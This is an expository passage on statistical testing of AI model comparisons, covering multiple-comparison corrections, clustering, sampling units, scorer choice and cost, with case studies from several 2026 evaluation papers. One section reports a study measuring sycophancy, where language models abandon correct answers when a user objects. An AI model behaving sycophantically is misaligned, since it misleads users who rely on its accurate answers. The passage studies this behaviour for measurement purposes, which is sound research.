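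The wild-cluster bootstrap is a third option. The analyst multiplies all the differences in a cluster by one random weight, recalculates the mean and its cluster-based standard error, and repeats this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of the resulting t statistics at least as far from zero as the observed one. If the weights are only +1 and −1, this amounts to flipping the signs of whole clusters. Bodner used Webb's six weights, which are ±√½, ±1 and ±√1.5. With five clusters, they give 7,776 combinations instead of 32, which allows smaller p-values. The evidence still comes from five clusters, and the result depends more on the method's assumptions.

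Leaving out each cluster in turn also helps. Kotawala did this with the 14 MMLU-Pro subjects. The number of pairs short of N\* fell from 6 to 5 when health, law or psychology was left out and stayed at 6 for each of the other 11 subjects, so no single subject explained the whole change from 4 to 6. For the phishing emails, the same procedure would have identified the template responsible.

Adding items from the same clusters rarely reduces the standard error much. As the clusters grow, the variance of the mean falls toward a lower limit of σ_D² × ICC/K, where K is the number of clusters. For the models ranked fourth and fifth on MMLU-Pro, even unlimited questions in the same 14 subjects would reduce the standard error by less than 2%, whereas doubling the number of subjects while keeping the total at 12,032 questions would reduce it by about 28%.

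With only two or three clusters, the data contain almost no information about how much clusters vary, and none of these methods can provide it. The evaluator can still make a claim about those particular clusters, as Bodner did for a set of toxic and harmless prompts, keeping two results as confirmed but only for the two classes tested.

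## Published comparisons: how often systems are tested and what correction changed

*Measuring What Matters* (2025), by Bean and colleagues, reviewed more than 400 papers that introduce benchmarks for language models and found that only about 16% used any statistical analysis to compare the models. Chandrahas reports that a 2018 study by Dror and colleagues found that papers at a leading conference and journal in language processing routinely omitted or misapplied significance tests. In 2020, Card and colleagues found that many standard test sets were too small to detect the improvements that papers claimed. These surveys don't show how many of the claimed improvements were false, because a ranking published without a test can still be right.

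The six papers below all report tests in enough detail to show how a different correction, family, test or scorer would have changed the result. Papers like this are unusual, so these cases cannot show how often such choices matter across the field. Because the true differences are unknown, a finding that a correction removes may have been real or false, though later data provide a partial check in three cases.

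### Ninety tests of four language models

Chang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP*, tested four language models on 253 replies by Japanese companies to investors' questions. The models placed each reply on a five-point scale from strong refusal to strong commitment. With the standard instructions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 61.7% of the items, GPT-5.4 on 56.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro on 55.3% and Qwen3-235B on 54.2%. A system that always answered "weak commitment" would have been right on 54.9%.

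A paired bootstrap of the six differences gave two p-values below 0.05, for Claude's leads over Qwen (0.012) and Gemini (0.040). Holm's first threshold for six tests is 0.0083, so neither lead is significant after the correction. Neither would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg either.

The study was too small to reliably detect gaps of the size it observed, the largest of which was 7.5 percentage points. Chang and colleagues put the smallest difference detectable at 80% power at 5 to 7 points, assuming that two models differ in correctness on 20% to 30% of items. But an observed gap of 5 to 7 points only just reaches significance, so the study would detect a true gap of that size about half the time. The formula for N\* gives 8 to 10 points for 80% power, or 10 to 12 with a Bonferroni correction for six tests.

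They then repeated the comparison with five versions of the instructions and three temperatures, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Testing six pairs under all 15 combinations took 90 sign-flip tests. Without correction, 41 were significant at 5%. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 17 remained significant, and after Holm correction, 5 did.

The 36 differences that lost significance when correction reduced the count from 41 to 5 may still be real. If all 90 null hypotheses were true, an average of only 4.5 tests would reject at the 5% level, so most of the 41 probably reflect real differences in those settings. The 24 results that failed the Benjamini–Hochberg correction all had p-values between 0.01 and 0.05.

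The five comparisons that remained significant after Holm correction all involve Qwen. Qwen lost to Claude in two of them, under one version of the instructions, and to GPT in the other three, under another version. Claude ranked highest overall, but it was not significantly better than GPT or Gemini in any of the 15 settings, even with the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

All 90 tests also use the same 253 items, so an unusual set of items could affect many of them at once. An evaluator who wants to know which model is better across these settings could average each model's results on each item and run six tests instead of 90. The claim would then be about average performance, but Holm's first threshold would rise from 0.00056 to 0.0083.

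An earlier draft used 500 bootstrap resamples per test, which made 0.004 the smallest possible p-value. That is about seven times Holm's first threshold, so no result could have been significant. The published version uses 100,000 random sign patterns.

### Three gaps on a leaderboard without item-level results

In July 2026, Chandrahas tested the differences in accuracy among nine language models on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using accuracies from a table published in 2024. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

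The table gives only each model's overall accuracy, not which questions it answered correctly. Chandrahas therefore rebuilt a list of right and wrong answers for each model from its total and used an unpaired test. The p-values below come from a normal approximation, and the last column shows what a paired test would give if two models' results had a correlation of 0.5.

| Comparison | Gap, in points | Unpaired p | Paired p, correlation 0.5 |
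|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo over Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.017 | 0.0008 |
| Llama 3 70B over Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.0016 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.029 | 0.0020 |

Each gap would be significant in a single unpaired test. These are the three largest p-values of the 36, so Holm's correction multiplies the smallest of them by only 3. That gives just over 0.05 in this approximation, and 0.065 with Chandrahas's random permutations. The correction then raises the other two adjusted values to the same level. All three gaps would be significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, because its last few thresholds are close to 0.05.

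Pairing would probably have mattered more than the choice of correction. A correlation of about 0.1 would be enough to make all three gaps significant under Holm. In Kotawala's 40 leaderboard comparisons, the median saving from pairing corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5. Chandrahas acknowledges that a paired analysis would find at most three non-significant gaps.

Two other problems would remain. The accuracies are rounded to a tenth of a point, so the gap of 0.8 could be anything from 0.7 to 0.9, which would put the unpaired p-value anywhere from 0.056 to 0.014. The source table also does not show whether all nine models were run under the same conditions, and no significance test can correct for differences in those conditions.

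### Bonferroni, Holm and the choice of a rule

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, report a case in which using Holm's correction instead of Bonferroni's changed a decision. They used HUMAINE, a collection of comparisons in which people judged two AI systems on four criteria and also named an overall winner. They tested which of seven rules for combining the four judgements could reliably predict the overall winner. A rule could decline to name a winner, but when it did name one, its error rate had to be below 2.5%. These tests compare each rule with a fixed limit, so they are not tests of paired differences.

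Of the seven rules, the one that reaches a decision most often picks the system that leads on more criteria. In the data used for selection, it made 404 errors in 17,621 decisions, or 2.3%. An exact binomial test against the 2.5% limit gives p = 0.0397. The rule fails under the Bonferroni correction, which sets the threshold at 0.05/7, or 0.0071. Under the Holm correction, the other six rules pass first, so this one is tested at 0.05 and passes.

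Pan and colleagues then chose the rule with the widest coverage from each of four short lists. With Bonferroni, the four lists led to four different rules, which decided between 65% and 80% of later comparisons. With Holm, every list led to the majority rule, which decided 88%.

In a later release of the data, the majority rule made 487 errors in 25,162 decisions (1.9%), which supports the conclusion reached with Holm's correction. But the error rate was higher on hard cases than on easy ones. The majority rule made 2,002 decisions that the best of the Bonferroni choices did not make, and 263 of them (13%) were wrong. An evaluator who cares about these extra decisions should test them separately.

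The result is also sensitive to clustering. The same person could contribute several comparisons, but the data do not identify participants, so the tests treat every comparison as independent. A design effect of only about 1.14 would raise the p-value above 0.05, and the majority rule would then fail under the Holm correction as well.

### Three families for one p-value

*Sycophancy* is a language model's tendency to give up a correct answer when a user objects. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) examined how a test's wording affects measured sycophancy in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. In one experiment, they moved an answer-format instruction from the user's objection to the original question. On 36 items, this made one model give in 19.0 percentage points more often and another 7.8 points less often. The difference between these two effects had a p-value of 0.0059.

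Holm's correction is reported for three families of tests. At the 0.05 level, a p-value of 0.0059 passes only if at most eight hypotheses, including its own, are left to test.

| Family | Hypotheses left | Threshold | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 primary tests | 3 | 0.0167 | Yes |
| 13 tests of the instruction's position | 12 | 0.0042 | No |
| All 41 tests | 24 | 0.0021 | No |

Gupta and colleagues adopt the family of six. They argue that a correction should not penalise a hypothesis for being replicated, or give a control experiment the same weight as a main claim. These are reasonable arguments, but they are more convincing if the researcher chooses the family before seeing the p-values.

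The paper's tables show that the choice of family also changes a second verdict, although the paper says it changes only the first. An earlier benchmark had reported that models give in more often when the objection comes before their answer than after it. Gupta and colleagues found the reverse in three of five comparisons when both objections named a specific answer. One reversal has a p-value of 0.0162, which is significant in the family of six tests but not in the family of 41. The other two have p-values below one in a million and remain significant in both families.

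Applying the Benjamini–Hochberg correction to all 41 tests would keep both disputed findings. The p-value of 0.0059 ranks 18th and is below its threshold of 0.022, and the p-value of 0.0162 ranks 20th and is below its threshold of 0.024. A researcher willing to limit the false discovery rate instead of the family-wise error rate would not need to justify correcting over only the narrow family of tests. However, many of the 41 tests reuse the same answers, so the usual conditions for Benjamini–Hochberg may not hold.

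The result also depended on which items were included. The 19.0-point effect has a p-value of 0.046 on the 36 items that both models had originally answered correctly. Over all 42 items that the first model had answered correctly, the effect is 14.3 points and the p-value is 0.085. Gupta and colleagues therefore do not count that effect as confirmed on its own.

### Later tests and earlier findings

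Bodner planned a separate Holm correction for the tests in each run of experiments. The first four runs contained 29 tests, and 25 of them passed. Correcting all 29 together would remove two of these findings, whose adjusted p-values would be 0.052 and 0.070.

The first of these, from the first run, narrowly misses significance, with a raw p-value of 0.0087 against a threshold of 0.0083. It would have stayed significant if the family had covered only the first three runs, so the five tests in the fourth run alone changed the outcome. If a whole research programme were one family, a researcher could never treat an early result as settled. Correcting within each run avoids this, but each additional run then increases the chance of a false finding somewhere in the programme. The full study contains 198 planned tests.

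The choice of sampling unit had a larger effect than the choice of family. Bodner rechecked the 25 passes by resampling whole classes of items, and 15 remained confirmed. The other 10 were downgraded, mostly because they held only when individual items were resampled.

One of the downgraded claims was that additions to a request, such as polite phrases, change a model's accuracy by less than 2 points. Resampling items gave an adjusted p-value of 0.00075. Resampling classes instead, with a wild bootstrap, gave 0.086. Requiring the claim to hold separately for each way of wording the question gave 0.14, and making both changes gave 0.39.

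A later run on 2,400 fresh items, with five personas and five polite phrases, resolved most of the doubt. The average effects were −0.3 points for personas and −0.1 for politeness, and the 90% intervals, based on resampling classes, stayed within about one point of zero. This supports the claim for the average over wordings, but not for every wording separately.

### Seven rejections or three

In the November 2026 paper *Visual Skill Recertification Across Model Changes*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues studied small programs that tell a vision model which parts of a screenshot to enlarge before it clicks. After switching to a new model, a developer must decide which of these programs to keep. One method re-reads the enlarged images saved from the old model, then corrects the result with a limited number of full runs on the new one. The researchers compared this method with two other methods in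 four settings, for a total of eight one-sided tests. The sampling units were desktop applications, 24 in two of the settings and 12 in the other two.

Each method randomly selects which tasks to run in full. The original analysis averaged the results over 20 such selections, and a later one used 10,000. The table shows how many of the eight tests were significant after Holm's correction.

| Test | 20 random choices | 10,000 random choices |
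|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 7 | 5 |
| Sign-flip | 3 | 2 |
| Paired t-test | 3 | 2 |

With 20 random choices, the bootstrap and the sign-flip test disagreed on four comparisons after Holm's correction. Before correction, the bootstrap p-values for these comparisons were between 0.004 and 0.014, and the smallest sign-flip p-value was about 0.029. At least three of the four sign-flip p-values were below 0.05, so the tests would have agreed on those comparisons without a correction. They disagreed because only the bootstrap p-values were small enough to pass Holm's stricter thresholds. The sign-flip results are more credible here because bootstrap p-values tend to be too small with so few units.

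Agreement between the tests did not guarantee a reliable result either. In one setting, the new method led both rivals by 1.0 point, and all three tests found these leads significant, with adjusted p-values of 0.002 for the bootstrap and 0.007 for the sign-flip test. But with 10,000 random choices, both leads shrank to within about 0.01 points of zero.

The tests, which flipped signs or resampled applications, could not detect this because every application's score was an average over the same 20 random choices. A lucky set of choices raised the method's score on many applications together, and the tests treated those gains as independent evidence. Zhang and colleagues estimate that this noise alone had a standard error of 0.3 to 0.7 points, about as large as the differences they were testing. The researchers reduced it by repeating the random choices many more times, which required no new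 model runs because they had stored all the answers.

The set of applications used to decide which programs to keep also added uncertainty. When Zhang and colleagues resampled those applications too, all 16 intervals comparing the method with its competitors included zero. They conclude that the method's advantage is not established beyond the applications they used.

They also disclose that they chose the family of eight tests after seeing uncorrected lower limits for the differences. The comparisons were in the original plan, but the correction was not entirely independent of the results.

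### Changing the scorer

Replacing the scorer can have a much larger effect than changing the correction. In another experiment, Pan and colleagues used data in which four people rated each pair of answers for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. Under a fixed rule, an answer won only if it was better than the other on at least one criterion and worse on none. They applied this rule to one person's ratings, then to the average ratings of the other three, and compared each result with the first person's overall preference.

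On the same 2,707 comparisons, the rule contradicted the person's overall preference 16 times when it used their own ratings and 780 times when it used the other three people's ratings. Switching to the others' ratings turned 772 correct predictions into errors and 8 errors into correct predictions. The difference would remain significant under any correction discussed here, even after allowing for repeated raters and prompts. The 95% interval for the increase in errors is 25 to 32 percentage points. Anyone's overall preference is likely to fit their own ratings best, so this result does not mean that the other three people were wrong. But an evaluator must decide whose judgement the costs represent before testing a difference.

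The scoring formula can also change which model ranks first. Chang and colleagues ranked their four models by five measures. Claude came first on exact accuracy, but Gemini came first on accuracy in each model's worst category. The rarest category contains only two items, so one answer can move that score by 50 percentage points. Another measure gave full credit for answers within one step of the correct one, and always answering "weak commitment" scored 91%. Chang and colleagues excluded both measures from the main ranking under a rule they had set before ranking the models.

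When a language model does the scoring, evaluators need to check its errors separately for each system or condition. Gupta and colleagues had four people label 48 of the responses that a model had judged in their experiments. On the 38 responses that were not truncated, the model agreed with the majority label 83% of the time, while pairs of people agreed with each other 78% of the time. The model's errors were mostly in one direction, and the researchers argue that these errors largely cancel because they were about equally common in every condition. That is plausible, but each of the six conditions had only about six complete responses, too few to rule out a difference that matters.

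### Comparisons in money and computing requests

Some published comparisons also measure running costs. Lamberti's July 2026 experiment on editing R code reported both correctness and the cost of using hosted models. Costs usually differ between two versions on almost every task, so nearly all 36 tasks could contribute to a sign-flip test of cost, whereas a test of pass-or-fail scores uses only the tasks that one version passes and the other fails.

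A fair comparison must count everything each system uses. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the new method and its rivals had the same limit on full runs, but the new method also made one extra request per task to re-read the stored images. In one setting, this brought its total to 257 requests per program, compared with 161 for the rival that ran a random selection of tasks. When both made the same total number of requests, the new method did better than that rival in one of the four settings and worse in two. The intervals excluded zero in all three, but they did not account for the choice of applications used to make the decisions.

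Bodner gives prices, so running costs can be weighed against errors. One design sends a model labelled examples with every request. A second sends only the item and combines the model's answer with simple classifiers on the user's own computer. The second design saves at most about 7 cents in fees per 1,000 decisions, but its accuracy was 0.7 points lower, which is 7 more errors per 1,000 decisions. It therefore saves at most about one cent per extra error. The 90% interval for the accuracy difference runs from 1.6 points worse to 0.1 points better, so the accuracy loss is not established. If the true loss is close to 0.7 points, the second design costs more overall whenever an average error costs more than about a cent, even before counting the work of maintaining the classifiers.
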